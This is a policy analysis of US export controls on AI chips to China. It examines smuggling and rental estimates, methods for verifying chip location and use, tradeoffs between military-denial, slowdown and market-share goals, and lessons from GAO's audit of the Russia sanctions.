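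Smuggling estimates are just as uncertain. The Center for a New American Security estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The Megaspeed case shows why the range is so wide. Johnson cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia, enough to buy 300,000 to 400,000 chips at an assumed $30,000 to $40,000 each. Only some of those chips may have gone to China. If 5 percent did, Megaspeed diverted 15,000 to 20,000 chips. If half did, the company alone diverted more than the median estimate for all smuggling in 2024.

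These figures measure different things. CNAS estimated one year's flow of smuggled chips, while ChinaTalk estimated a stock built up over several years. A count of chips also treats an H20 and a B300 alike, whereas a count of H100-equivalents does not. Adding smuggled chips to rented ones could count some twice, because an operator might divert servers from their declared destination to another Southeast Asian data centre and rent them to a Chinese company there.

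### Verifying where chips are and who uses them

Better data would require someone to check the chips after export. Avellar and Grunewald examine ten methods that officials, exporters or outside auditors could put into use within about a year. They rate each for effectiveness and sort them by whether they verify a chip's location, its user or its use. These five cover all three:

| Method | Verifies | Rated effectiveness |
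|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection of serial numbers | Location | High |
| Timing a chip's replies to a trusted server | Location | High |
| Random requests to return chips at short notice | Location | High |
| Customer background checks by the seller | User | Medium |
| Audits of how much compute a cloud company supplies to each customer | Use | Medium |

The timing method relies on the speed of light, which is about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre. If a trusted server in Singapore gets a chip's signed reply within 2 milliseconds, the chip is at most 200 kilometres away, because the signal has to go there and back. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, could not reply in less than 26 milliseconds. A slow reply does not prove that the chip is far away, because network congestion can also delay a nearby chip's reply. The method also reveals little about chips that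 have not yet been switched on, such as those in a warehouse or on a ship.

Random return requests could measure the rate of diversion, which the smuggling estimates do not. If officials chose 300 exported chips at random and every one came back, they could be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 1 percent of the chips were missing. The sample would have to include chips from every reseller, and officials would need a complete list to draw it from. Current rules do not require most buyers to keep inventory logs, and BIS's export filings record shipments, not what a data centre holds today.

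None of the location methods detects renting, because a B300 in Johor that works all day for Alibaba is still at the location listed in its export papers. The most relevant method for the remote access rule is the audit of cloud companies, in which an auditor compares the compute each customer receives with the provider's records and the customer's ownership. The rule requires data centres that serve companies from embargoed countries to identify their end users, but customers can still hide behind shell companies, so the audits would also need background checks. BIS is short of staff and uses outdated technology. The administration has requested $450 million for it for the 2027 fiscal year, but Avellar and Grunewald expect that sum to leave a gap even if Congress approves it. They favour accredited private auditors, but no accreditation system exists yet.

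### The first two weeks

The earliest evidence is mostly about plans. AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026), a Reuters report from 2 December, says the three companies are moving part of their 2027 budgets for Nvidia chips and rented compute to Chinese suppliers. Tencent, which had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan on Nvidia chips, may move as much as half its budget for buying and renting them. None of the three had settled on an amount, because they were waiting to see how strictly Washington would enforce the rule. Chinese factories may also be unable to make enough chips, and the rule makes it harder for Chinese designers to use TSMC or Samsung instead.

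*Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that the price of renting a B300 fell 7 percent, from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 on 24 November. Stan (2026), in *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers*, quotes the chief executive of Liquid Compute, which publishes the price index, as saying that Asian providers are "trying to broker it into the US". This is what one would expect if Chinese customers were leaving. But the period began almost three weeks before the rule took effect, and one price index is not enough to distinguish lost Chinese demand from a growing supply of chips.

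Other measures came at almost the same time as the rule. Nvidia had already told cloud customers to earn at least 51 percent of their revenue outside China, according to Udinmwen's *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (7 November 2026). Washington also blacklisted Megaspeed and its Malaysian unit, Speedmatrix, and Malaysia then advised its data centres not to host or serve seven blacklisted companies (CNA, *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms*, 2026). The clearest case so far of a company cutting ties resulted from the blacklist. *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (Malaysiakini, 2026) reports that DayOne Data Centers ended its dealings with Speedmatrix after the listing. An evaluator should not count this as an effect of the remote access rule.

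Evidence about models has the same difficulty. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), another Reuters report, describes delays at two Chinese developers. Z.AI had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November. A person familiar with the matter blamed the delay partly on American companies' safeguards against distillation, and said the new rule could push the release into 2027. Moonshot AI expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas compute.

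Moonshot's forecast is unusually useful because it includes an indicator, a baseline and a condition that someone could check. But it is only a company's expectation, and the interval between releases is a rough measure. On 23 November Z.AI released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, and said a new design let it match models several times its size.

BIS could use the February deadline to collect the missing baseline for rented compute. Existing providers must apply for licences to keep Chinese customers that exceed the threshold. BIS could ask each applicant how much TPP it was supplying to those customers on 18 November, the day before the rule took effect. For a complete baseline, BIS would also have to ask providers that dropped their Chinese customers instead of applying.

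## How the goals conflict

Suppose BIS collected that baseline and later found that Chinese companies were renting half as much American compute. With the same correct facts, an official who wants to slow Chinese developers would call the fall a success, while one who wants to keep them as customers would call it a failure.

### The same event under each goal

The entries below give the verdict under each goal if an evaluator knows that the event happened and nothing else.

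| Event | Military-denial goal | Slowdown goal | Market-share goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed sales to China rise | No information | Failure | Success |
| Huawei's output rises | No information | Failure | Failure |
| Smuggled volume falls | No information | Success | No information |
| The gap between American and Chinese models narrows | No information | Failure | No information |
| Investigators find a military chip purchase | Failure | No information | No information |

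Only the first row contains both a success and a failure. A licensed H200 delivered to Alibaba adds to China's compute and keeps Alibaba buying from Nvidia. Whether the sale meets the military-denial goal depends on who ends up with the chip, which a sales total doesn't include.

Higher output at Huawei is a setback for both the slowdown and market-share goals, though it hurts the market-share goal only if Huawei is growing faster than the Chinese market. Supporters of the slowdown goal would respond by tightening controls on chipmaking tools and memory, while supporters of the market-share goal would sell more Nvidia chips to China. Judging by their public orders, China's armed forces need so few chips that Huawei could supply them even if it made only 200,000 a year. More of the same chips would therefore not help them, though better ones would.

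A fall in smuggling leaves Chinese developers with less compute. It is weak evidence that the military has lost access, because the military can still fill its small orders from the chips that continue to arrive. For the market-share goal, the result depends on what the smugglers' customers do instead. American firms gain if those customers buy licensed Nvidia chips, but if they switch to Huawei, American firms lose users who had at least been writing software for Nvidia's platform.

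A narrower gap between American and Chinese models is a failure if the goal is to keep a lead. If the goal is to protect American chipmakers' market share, judging the result requires knowing which chips the Chinese developer used, since catching up on Nvidia hardware is compatible with that goal. The military entry is blank because the gap measures Chinese models against American ones, while a model's military usefulness depends on whether it is good enough for the job.

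A military purchase of sixteen chips changes neither the frontier nor Nvidia's market share, but it is a small failure under the military-denial goal. A rise in the number of such purchases discovered might only mean that investigators were looking harder. The other four events dominate public argument about the controls, but none of them shows whether the controls are denying chips to the Chinese military.

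### What each goal recommends

The goals also lead to different rules.

| Policy | Military-denial goal | Slowdown goal | Market-share goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip thresholds | Low and fairly stable, at the level useful for weapons work | Rising as frontier training and Chinese chips advance | High, just below the newest American chips |
| End-user checks | Strict for every buyer, however small | Concentrated on large buyers and on total compute | Light and quick |
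| Foreign cloud access | None for military-linked users, at any scale | No large clusters for Chinese developers | Open, to keep customers on American chips |
| Sales volume | Unlimited to civilian buyers, if the checks work | As low as possible | As high as possible |

The goals call for different chip thresholds because they target different tasks. Simulating airflow over a missile takes roughly the same amount of computation every year. But the compute in a frontier training run has grown about 4.2-fold a year since 2018, according to McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, so a threshold meant to hold back such runs goes out of date quickly. Under the market-share goal, the best chip on offer must also beat Huawei's, or few people will buy it. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* recommends letting Nvidia and AMD sell China highly capable chips,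 though not the most capable. *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, goes further. It supports the sales but objects to the 25 percent fee, which makes it harder to take business from Huawei.

End-user checks matter most for military denial, but they are the weakest part of the system. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) argues that export controls assume someone can verify how buyers use a chip after the sale and detect diversion through third countries, but provide no way to do either. Rough totals are enough to judge the slowdown goal, whereas the military goal may fail if the checks miss one buyer in a thousand.

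Military orders are tiny, so losing them to stricter checks would cost American sellers almost nothing. Denying chips to military buyers conflicts with keeping market share because those buyers are hard to tell apart from civilian ones. If BIS could reliably identify every military buyer, it could block sales to them and allow sales to everyone else.

The policy is supposed to protect American firms' market share, but selling chips to China could help Nvidia while hurting American cloud providers. McGuire argues that large H200 sales would let Chinese companies build AI data centres abroad and compete with American cloud providers, something they have hardly done so far. A market-share target therefore has to specify whether it covers chips or cloud services.

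### How much does a sale add to China's compute?

Slowdown and market share conflict most directly over sales volume, and the size of the conflict depends on one quantity. Suppose American companies sell S units of compute to China, and each unit sold displaces d units of equal Chinese-made compute, meaning compute that Chinese chipmakers would otherwise have made and sold. China's compute then grows by:

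S(1 − d)

For illustration, let China make 300,000 units a year without the sales, and let American companies sell 200,000.

| d | Chinese-made units | China's total new compute | Increase due to the sales | American share of new compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300,000 | 500,000 | 200,000 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 200,000 | 400,000 | 100,000 | 50% |
| 1 | 100,000 | 300,000 | 0 | 67% |

If the exported chips fully displace Chinese ones (d = 1), exporting them doesn't set back the slowdown goal and takes 200,000 units of sales from Chinese chipmakers, so supporters of both goals should approve. If they displace none (d = 0), the sales bring in revenue but take no orders from Huawei, and China gets all the extra compute.

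Many arguments about the H200 depend on an unstated value of d. McGuire calculated that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more compute than its own annual chip production could until 2028 or 2029. He added the H200s to Huawei's forecast output without reducing that output, which amounts to assuming d = 0. ITIF expected the sales to divert money from Chinese chipmakers to American ones, which requires a d well above zero.

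### Why d is probably low now

d stays near 0 as long as Chinese chipmakers sell everything they can make. Analysts cited in Cao's *Why Nvidia's H200 is unlikely to derail chip ambitions of China's Huawei* expected this because Chinese demand for compute left room for both American and domestic chips. McGuire's supply estimates support this. He estimated that even if Huawei made two million AI chips in 2026, far more than most analysts expected, their combined computing power would be about 4 percent of Nvidia's output.

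Chinese production also limits d in any single year, because sales cannot displace more chips than Chinese factories would have made. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), from the Institute for Progress, estimated that the January rule could permit up to one million chip exports, giving Chinese laboratories about four times the compute that China could manufacture that year. If all those chips had arrived, d could not have exceeded about 0.25. At least three quarters of the imported compute would have been a net gain for China even if every domestic AI chip line had shut down.

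Nvidia, by contrast, warned the US government in a report that The Wire China reviewed that Huawei's stockpile and SMIC's growing capacity gave Huawei the flexibility to satisfy global demand for AI chips. If that were true, Huawei would have chips to spare, and a sale by Nvidia could displace one of Huawei's. McGuire and Nvidia disagree about whether Huawei has spare chips, which its order books would show. Both claims call for caution, because Nvidia was lobbying to sell the H200 and McGuire's production estimates date back to 2025.

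According to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, SMIC devoted a fairly small share of its capacity to Ascend chips because smaller phone processors were better business, but this could change quickly. A shortage of Nvidia chips might persuade SMIC to switch lines from phones to AI, in which case H200 sales would displace some Ascend production after all. But Ascend chips also need high-bandwidth memory. McGuire cites an estimate that Huawei could have as many as 1.5 million Ascend dies (the bare pieces of silicon) produced in 2025 but finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips for lack of memory. While memory is the bottleneck, switching lines would produce few additional chips.

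Counting chips instead of compute overstates d. DeepSeek's researchers found that Huawei's Ascend 910C performs about 60 percent as well as an H100, and the H200 has more memory bandwidth than the H100. A company that cancels one Ascend 910C for each H200 it buys therefore displaces at most about 0.6 units of compute per unit bought, so China still gains compute.

### Why d could rise over several years

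Culpium's *Steelmanning Trump's Backflip on Nvidia Sales to China* explains that Chinese chipmakers spend revenue from domestic orders on research and new factories, so a sale today can also prevent later production. Over five years, an H200 could in principle displace more Chinese compute than it provides. In that case d would exceed 1, and selling chips would leave China with less compute than refusing to sell them. This is the strongest argument for the sales, but it depends on the long-run value of d, which nobody has estimated.

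Beijing's behaviour is some evidence that importing chips weakens China's incentive to build alternatives. Trump administration officials told Semafor that China's apparent plans to limit H200 purchases showed that the Communist Party also thought so. McGuire reads Beijing's earlier refusal of the H20 as a negotiating tactic to get better chips. But Beijing kept restricting the H200 after it had been offered that stronger chip, which fits the officials' reading better.

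Chinese policy can also keep d low. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia weighs expanding H200 production as demand outstrips supply* describes a proposal in Beijing to cap each company's Nvidia purchases relative to its purchases of domestic accelerators. Under such a rule, a company that wanted more H200s would have to order more Huawei chips, and if Huawei could supply them, d would be negative. Just Security argues that Chinese developers will diversify regardless. DeepSeek, for example, trains on American chips while adapting its software to run finished models on Chinese ones. If companies like DeepSeek keep buying domestic chips as insurance, American sales will displace fewer domestic chips.

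### What the sales cost American buyers

The calculation covers only China's compute, but a lead also depends on how much compute American companies have. The Institute for Progress estimated that making 100,000 H200s for China could delay about 75,000 B200s, a newer and more powerful Nvidia chip, because both use the same scarce memory. American customers would lose about 1.7 units of total processing performance for each unit sent to China. This assumes that memory suppliers cannot expand and that American buyers would have taken the B200s. The institute found only weak evidence of a similar loss when Nvidia sells H200s already in stock. Where the loss occurs, it does not depend on d, so new production for China would shrink the American lead in compute even at d = 1.

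An evaluator can estimate d from how sales of Chinese chips change when American supply changes. Nvidia stopped shipping H200s to China in November 2026. If, hypothetically, it delivers 100,000 fewer units over the following year and Chinese chipmakers deliver 20,000 more than they had planned, d is about 0.2. The weakness of this method is that it needs production forecasts from before the halt. An evaluator could also compare companies that received many H200s with similar companies that did not, and check which bought more domestic chips.

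Knowing d would settle only part of the dispute. If d were 0.5, officials would still have to decide whether the benefits of selling 200,000 chips justify adding 100,000 units to China's compute. But people who disagree about whether sales help or harm the United States would at least agree on how much compute the sales add.

### Controls as a bargaining tool

A government can also impose a control in order to trade it away. The clearest case is the Affiliates Rule, which BIS published on 30 September 2025. The Entity List names organisations individually, so a listed company could keep buying through a subsidiary that BIS had not named. The new rule automatically applied the same restrictions to any company at least 50 percent owned by listed entities or listed military end users. BIS's *Expansion of End-User Controls To Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* gives the purpose as addressing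 "diversion concerns". The rule covered more than chips, but it closed a gap that mattered for the military-denial goal.

Nine days later China announced broad new controls on rare earths, the metals used in magnets, cars and chipmaking equipment. Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea at the end of October and agreed a truce. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025), China would suspend the October controls and issue general licences, or standing permissions, for exports of rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite to American users. The United States would suspend the Affiliates Rule for a year. *China to suspend some rare earth curbs, probes on U.S. chip firms* (Lowenkron, 2025) reported the two suspensions as an exchange.

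BIS did not describe the suspension that way. In its Federal Register notice, it gave no reason and mentioned neither China nor rare earths. The only effect it estimated was 245 fewer licence applications. The law firm ArentFox Schiff noted that the treasury secretary had announced the suspension in a television interview before BIS acted. A year later, BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) moved the end date to 10 January 2027, again with no stated reason. On the day BIS published the extension, China extended its rare earth pause to the same date, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026).

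A control used for bargaining succeeds when the other government gives something up. The right indicators are the number of rare earth licences China issues, how quickly shipments arrive and how long the arrangement lasts. The five events in the first table provide no evidence on these. Such a control also achieves its goal when Washington lifts it, which ends any effect on Chinese compute or military buyers. An evaluator who expected the Affiliates Rule to reduce diversion would record its suspension as a failure, while one who expected it to secure rare earths would record a success.

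How much China conceded by suspending its controls also depends on the baseline. The suspension was a large concession compared with mid-October 2025, but compared with the day before the Affiliates Rule, much of it only returned the two countries to where they had been, especially if the American rule provoked the Chinese one. The general licences went further, since the White House said they would in effect remove controls dating back to 2023. By November 2026, however, China was renewing its suspensions two months at a time, which lets it restore the controls whenever talks go badly. Analysts cited in AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) judged that Trump had gained little from his three summits with Xi that year.

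China separated its military goal from its other goals more carefully than Washington did. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) reports that Beijing suspended its general ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States but kept the clause that bans exports to American military users. BIS suspended the whole Affiliates Rule, including the part covering companies owned by military end users. It could have kept that part and traded the rest, though Beijing might then have offered less.

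Bargaining makes the other indicators harder to read. When China refuses an American chip, it may have enough chips of its own or it may be holding out for better terms. *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen* (Ganglani, 2026) reports that by November 2026 export controls had replaced tariffs as the focus of the dispute, and that Washington had issued the remote access rule days before the two leaders met. A company cannot easily tell whether such a rule is permanent or an opening bid. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) reports that three allies, the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan, have had trouble planning their industries around American policy while it keeps changing.

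### Ranking the goals

Officials who accept more than one goal need a rule for when the goals collide. One method is to pursue a single goal and treat the others as limits. BIS might, for example, maximise American sales in China on condition that the sales add no more than L units to China's compute. The most it could then allow is:

S = L / (1 − d)

With an illustrative limit of 100,000 units, BIS could allow 100,000 sales if d is 0 and 200,000 if d is 0.5. If BIS reversed the order and minimised China's compute on condition that American firms kept 30 percent of the Chinese market, it would stop approving sales once those firms reached that share.

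The January H200 rule has roughly this form, allowing sales within a set of limits. One limit is that exports must not take chips from American customers. The Institute for Progress points out that BIS gave no method for checking this, so whoever reviews an application has to decide whether it meets the requirement.

Limits suit the military-denial goal well, because few people would accept helping a foreign missile programme in exchange for higher Nvidia revenue. Some chips will always leak, so a limit of zero military purchases would forbid all sales. Officials would have to choose how many such purchases to tolerate.

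The other method is to give each goal an explicit weight. Let b be the benefit of selling one unit and c the cost of one extra unit of Chinese compute. A sale is worth making if b is greater than c(1 − d), which is the same as:

d > 1 − b/c

Suppose one official thinks an extra unit of Chinese compute does twice as much harm as a sale does good, and another thinks it does four times as much. The first approves sales when d is above 0.5 and the second when it is above 0.75. They disagree about sales only when d is between 0.5 and 0.75, so a decent estimate of d might end the argument without either of them changing their mind about the harm.

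Nobody knows how much weight to give a unit of Chinese compute, and an official who sets the weight after seeing the result can justify anything. Limits are easier to check, because each one is either met or broken. For chip sales, it would probably be more workable to combine a firm limit on military purchases with weights, stated in advance, for the tradeoff between compute and sales.

### The case for leaving the goals vague

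Officials may avoid ranking the goals on purpose. In its November 2026 announcement, BIS named the global adoption of American technology and the protection of national security in one sentence without saying which had priority. A White House spokesman told Semafor that the administration wanted "the dominance of the American tech stack – without compromising on national security". People who mainly want sales can support that statement, as can people mainly worried about the Chinese military.

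Ranking the goals precisely would drive away some supporters. A member of Congress who votes for controls to keep chips from the Chinese military may not want to slow Chinese hospitals and internet companies, and one who wants to hold back China's AI industry may not care about Nvidia's market share. They can vote for the same bill if its purpose is broad enough.

Allies are a better-documented example. CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger*, written after the October 2023 rules, notes that Japan and the Netherlands restricted exports of chipmaking equipment without naming China as a country of concern. Their companies and governments did not necessarily share the American view of competition with China. If the United States had openly said that it aimed to hold back Chinese industry, those restrictions might have been harder to agree on, and the ones on Dutch machines were among the most effective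 parts of the policy. Stating a goal openly can also provoke China, as Lutnick's remark about addiction did.

When the purpose of the controls is vague, no result can count against them. CSIS called the idea that the United States and its allies could significantly slow Chinese chipmaking "a hypothesis—nothing more", and a hypothesis is useful only if some result would count against it. When Huawei grows, one faction concludes that the controls are failing and another that they need to be tighter. In May 2026, according to eWeek's *Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang said Nvidia had "largely conceded" China to Huawei and blamed the controls. A supporter of the slowdown goal could agree with him and still see no reason to change the policy.

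Vagueness also means that supporters who never settled the ranking of goals in the text of a rule have to argue over it in each licence, blacklisting and revision, as the Treasury and Commerce Department did over Megaspeed. The result depends on which officials take part, and it can change at the next meeting. Accepting a broad purpose was reasonable in 2022, when it helped get the first controls adopted quickly. It is harder to defend after four years of reversals, since much of the resulting harm now falls on the companies and allies whose support the vagueness was meant to keep.

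Members of a coalition can agree on what to measure even if they weight the goals differently. Supporters of the slowdown and market-share goals both need to know d, and both would benefit from reliable figures on Huawei's output and unsold stock. They could ask BIS to collect those figures without giving their reasons.

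## Controls on Russia: what auditors found when targets were missing

BIS has already run one large control programme without deciding in advance what to measure. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the Commerce Department restricted sales to Russia of chips, machine tools and many other goods. By January 2025 the State and Treasury departments had also sanctioned more than 6,000 people and organisations. Congress told GAO to oversee the emergency money it had approved for the war. GAO spent two years on the audit and tried to judge the sanctions and controls by their results in *Russia Sanctions and Export Controls* (2025).

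### Objectives the auditors had to infer

GAO first looked for a statement of what the government was trying to achieve. It asked the National Security Council, which coordinates policy between departments, whether the measures had overall objectives. The council supplied no strategy, and it declined to say whether its committees had ever assessed progress. The auditors then read nearly 300 press releases, along with rules, executive orders and joint statements by allied leaders, and sorted the aims they found into three categories:

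- damaging Russia's economy, including its revenue;
- hindering its war effort;
- holding accountable those who supported the war or abused human rights.

Eleven outside experts, four of them former US officials, generally agreed with these categories. Officials in the three departments gave GAO their own lists of objectives, none of which appeared in any agency document. Only State officials named accountability. No official named ending the war or changing Russia's behaviour, though one at State said sanctions could make peace talks more attractive to Russia.

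The stated aims also changed over time. In early 2022 State and Treasury promised severe costs for the whole Russian economy. By 2023 several press releases gave narrower aims, such as reducing revenue from metals and mining. An evaluator would judge the first aim by Russia's national output and the second by mining exports.

### Indicators without targets

The departments did collect figures.

| Department | Aims officials named | What it tracked | Reply to GAO's recommendations |
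|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce | Weaken Russia's ability to wage war; stop trade in sensitive goods, including through other countries; cut off luxury goods | Russia's import costs, wartime production and trade | Agreed |
| Treasury | Take away revenue and key inputs for the war | Tax revenue, national output and the oil sector | Agreed in principle |
| State | Reduce revenue, raise the cost of the war, disrupt military suppliers, block use of the financial system, hold people accountable | Trade in controlled goods, until May 2025 | Agreed in part |

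The agencies had indicators and often baselines, but no targets. Commerce, for example, had estimated how much more Russia was paying for critical goods but had never set a target for that increase. GAO suggested two possible targets, a set percentage fall in Russia's oil revenue and a specific fall in its imports of the goods most useful to its weapons makers.

The Justice Department's task force on Russian oligarchs had no numerical goals either. By November 2024 it had frozen, seized or won judgments over about $650 million in assets and charged more than 100 people. Officials said the results depended on investigations and contested court cases. That is a fair objection to quotas for prosecutions, but it doesn't apply to trade, which the government can measure without going to court.

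GAO made seven recommendations. In six of them, it asked each of the three departments to define objectives linked to measurable outcomes with targets, and then to assess its progress towards them. In the seventh, it asked State to assess the risks of losing the temporary funding that paid for most of its staff working on Russia sanctions. The main team had 78 contractors in January 2025 and 14 by August.

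State objected to "narrow, fixed, and measurable outcomes", arguing that sanctions are flexible tools. It also said GAO should have consulted the plans of its bureaus and embassies. GAO had read State's country strategy for Russia, which contained no such targets, and two bureau strategies that predated the invasion.

Commerce agreed with GAO but warned that too rigid a focus on particular outcomes could discourage creative approaches. For example, it concentrated on electronics early in the war, then widened its controls when analysis showed that other goods were also reaching the battlefield. A target set only for electronics would have missed those goods. GAO answered that departments can revise their targets as circumstances change. If they publish each revision with a date and a reason, an evaluator can still judge the earlier period by the earlier target.

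In June 2026, nine months after the audit, GAO still listed all seven recommendations as open, meaning it had not confirmed that any department had carried them out.

### How GAO estimated Russia's lost growth

For the economic category, GAO estimated a counterfactual using synthetic control. No single country resembles Russia closely enough to serve as a comparison, so GAO built one from a weighted mix of several countries. It considered oil producers and European economies but excluded countries that had sold more crude oil to the European Union to replace Russian supplies, as well as Venezuela, which was itself under sanctions. Twenty countries had enough data.

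The method then chose weights so that the mix matched Russia's averages for 2017 to 2021 on eight measures, including growth, inflation, income per person and dependence on oil. The estimated effect in each year is the difference between Russia's growth and the mix's growth:

effect = g(Russia) − [0.38 g(Poland) + 0.24 g(Mexico) + 0.21 g(Azerbaijan) + 0.12 g(Saudi Arabia) + 0.05 g(Algeria)]

Sudan was also included, with a weight of 0.004. GAO repeated the calculation while varying the pool one country at a time, which gives the ranges below.

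| Year | Effect on growth, in percentage points | Range | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | −6.3 | −7.6 to −5.4 | 0.06 |
| 2023 | +2.5 | +2.2 to +4.1 | 0.75 |
| 2024 | +1.2 | +1.0 to +2.1 | 0.88 |

GAO calculated the p-values by repeating the analysis for 15 other countries, as if each had invaded and been sanctioned. Russia's 2022 shortfall was the most extreme of the 16 results, which gives a p-value of 1/16, or about 0.06. Its 2023 and 2024 results were well within the range for the other countries, so GAO could not conclude that Russia's growth in those years differed from what it would otherwise have been. GAO found no similar drop when it moved the assumed start of the invasion and sanctions to 2019 or 2020.

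The 2022 result is good evidence of a large shock to the Russian economy, but the size of the estimate is less certain. Russia's output fell by a little over 1 percent that year, so a loss of 6.3 points implies that it would otherwise have grown by about 5 percent, compared with an average of 2 percent over the previous five years. Part of the difference may be recovery from the pandemic. Part may come from the war itself, which pushed up oil prices and may have helped Azerbaijan, Saudi Arabia and Algeria, which make up 38 percent of the mix. If the war did raise their growth, the estimated loss is too large. The matching period was also short. When GAO tried starting it in 2011, 2013 and 2015, the mix fitted Russia poorly, possibly because of the 2014 annexation of Crimea and the sanctions that followed.

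Even a perfect estimate would not measure the effect of sanctions alone, because the 6.3 points reflect everything that set Russia apart from the comparison countries in 2022. That includes the invasion, the sanctions and export controls of the United States and its allies, the emigration of skilled workers, Russia's decision to cut gas supplies to parts of Europe, and the interest rate rises and capital controls that Russia's central bank used to limit the damage. Isolating the effect of sanctions would require a similar country that had fought a similar war without them, and isolating the effect of American export controls would require one that had faced every measure except those controls.

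National output is also a poor measure of the war effort. Russia's military spending rose from 3.6 percent of output in 2021 to an estimated 7.1 percent in 2024. A State Department economist pointed out that building tanks raises output but isn't a productive use of resources. The recovery in 2023 may therefore mean either that sanctions had weakened or that Russia had moved more of its economy into arms production.

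Treasury estimated Russia's lost output by comparing actual output with forecasts made before the invasion. It put the loss at 5 percent in December 2023 and at a little over 2 percent in April 2024, after the International Monetary Fund had raised its estimates of Russian growth. A target based on such figures would need to specify which forecast to use.

### Listed goods, prices and parts in weapons

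GAO's evidence on the war effort is closer to what an evaluator of chip controls would need. In May 2023 BIS and its partners listed nine customs codes for components that Russia relied on in its weapons. By February 2024 this list, called the Common High Priority List, had grown to 50 codes in four tiers. The first tier covers parts that are critical to precision-guided weapons, not made in Russia and supplied by only a few manufacturers.

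GAO totaled the inflation-adjusted exports of these goods to Russia reported by 51 countries and Hong Kong. The total fell from $12.2 billion in 2021 to $7.3 billion in 2022, then rose to $8.2 billion in 2023, a third below the 2021 level. All of the 2023 increase came from the two lower tiers. Exports in the two upper tiers, which matter most for advanced weapons, fell again. An evaluator who looked only at the total would have concluded that the controls were weakening in every tier.

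Dollar totals also don't show changes in quantity. Commerce estimated that Russia was paying about 135 percent more for microelectronics than before the invasion. If prices had risen that much across the whole list, Russia's 2023 purchases would have been only about 29 percent of the 2021 quantity (0.67 ÷ 2.35). This is probably too low, because the list also includes machine tools and mechanical parts, and exporters may not report the markups that middlemen add. Russia's wartime demand could also account for some of the price rise. Combining its estimates, Commerce found a $5 billion gap between the critical goods Russia probably sought in 2023 and those it imported.

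Other figures suggest a smaller effect. A 2024 study by Bilousova and colleagues, which GAO reviewed, found that Russia's imports of listed goods in 2023 were only 10 percent below their level before the sanctions, while imports of a broader set of components the study considered critical were 28.8 percent lower. Some of the difference from GAO's figure may come from how governments report trade. Russia reported that its imports of listed goods from Turkey rose through 2023, while Turkey reported that its exports to Russia had fallen. GAO also could not use the United Nations trade database for Russia's imports after 2021 because it has no figures for those years.

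China was the largest gap in the controls, supplying nearly 80 percent of the listed goods that Russia received after the invasion. Between the invasion and January 2024, Chinese intermediaries sold Russia more than $2.3 billion of listed products made by U.S. and partner-country companies. Central Asian countries also sharply increased their sales of U.S.-controlled goods to Russia, which Commerce treated as a possible sign of diversion. Investigators found some listed products in Russian weapons.

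GAO concluded that the controls had hindered Russia's access to military technology without preventing it. The evidence supports that conclusion but does not settle whether the controls succeeded, because they had no target. For example, a one-third fall in listed imports would have met a target of a 25 percent reduction but missed a target of 50 percent.

### A quarter-century of similar findings

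GAO had been making similar criticisms since at least 2000, when it examined export limits on high-performance computers. The government rated these computers by their theoretical operations per second. GAO told Congress in 2007 that the system had been ineffective because buyers could link many weaker computers into a cluster more powerful than the limits allowed. It also considered theoretical speed an invalid measure of computing capability. BIS faced the clustering problem again with the A800 and H800, and it still rates chips by peak speed.

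In 2002 GAO found that China had cut its lag behind American chip manufacturing from about seven years in 1986 to two years or less. Officials had not studied what foreign suppliers could offer or the cumulative effect of American sales, so they could not justify their policy on chipmaking equipment. By 2007 Commerce had still not acted on GAO's recommendations. A separate GAO review found that Commerce had checked how exported goods were used for only 428 of the 7,680 licences it approved for countries of concern between 2000 and 2002, about 6 percent. China in particular limited access to the sites.

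As of 2006, Commerce had no performance measures for how well its controls protected American interests. The following year, GAO testified that neither Commerce nor State had systematically assessed its control system. Commerce officials said they had reviewed their system after the September 2001 attacks and found no need for fundamental change, but they kept no record of how they reached that conclusion, so GAO could not evaluate it.

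GAO's *Economic Sanctions* (2019) separates impact, such as damage to a country's economy, from effectiveness, which is whether sanctions achieve the policy goal behind them. Treasury, State and Commerce all assessed impact, but none had assessed effectiveness on its own. Officials gave three reasons:

- sanctions are hard to separate from other influences on a government's behaviour;
- policy goals change while a programme is running;
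- reliable data are sometimes missing.

They added that no rule required them to try. The second reason is the weakest, because a government whose goals change has even more need to write them down. Congress had by then ordered officials to keep evaluating how export controls affect American leadership, but not whether the controls achieve their security goals.

Treasury officials accepted much of this criticism two years later. U.S. Treasury's *The Treasury 2021 Sanctions Review* (2021) recommends tying sanctions to "clear, discrete objectives". Before proposing sanctions, officials were to ask whether they:

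- support a clear objective within a broader strategy;
- are the right tool for the circumstances;
- take account of the likely effects on the target, the American economy and allies;
- include a plan for working with other countries;
- will be easy to understand, enforceable and, where possible, reversible.

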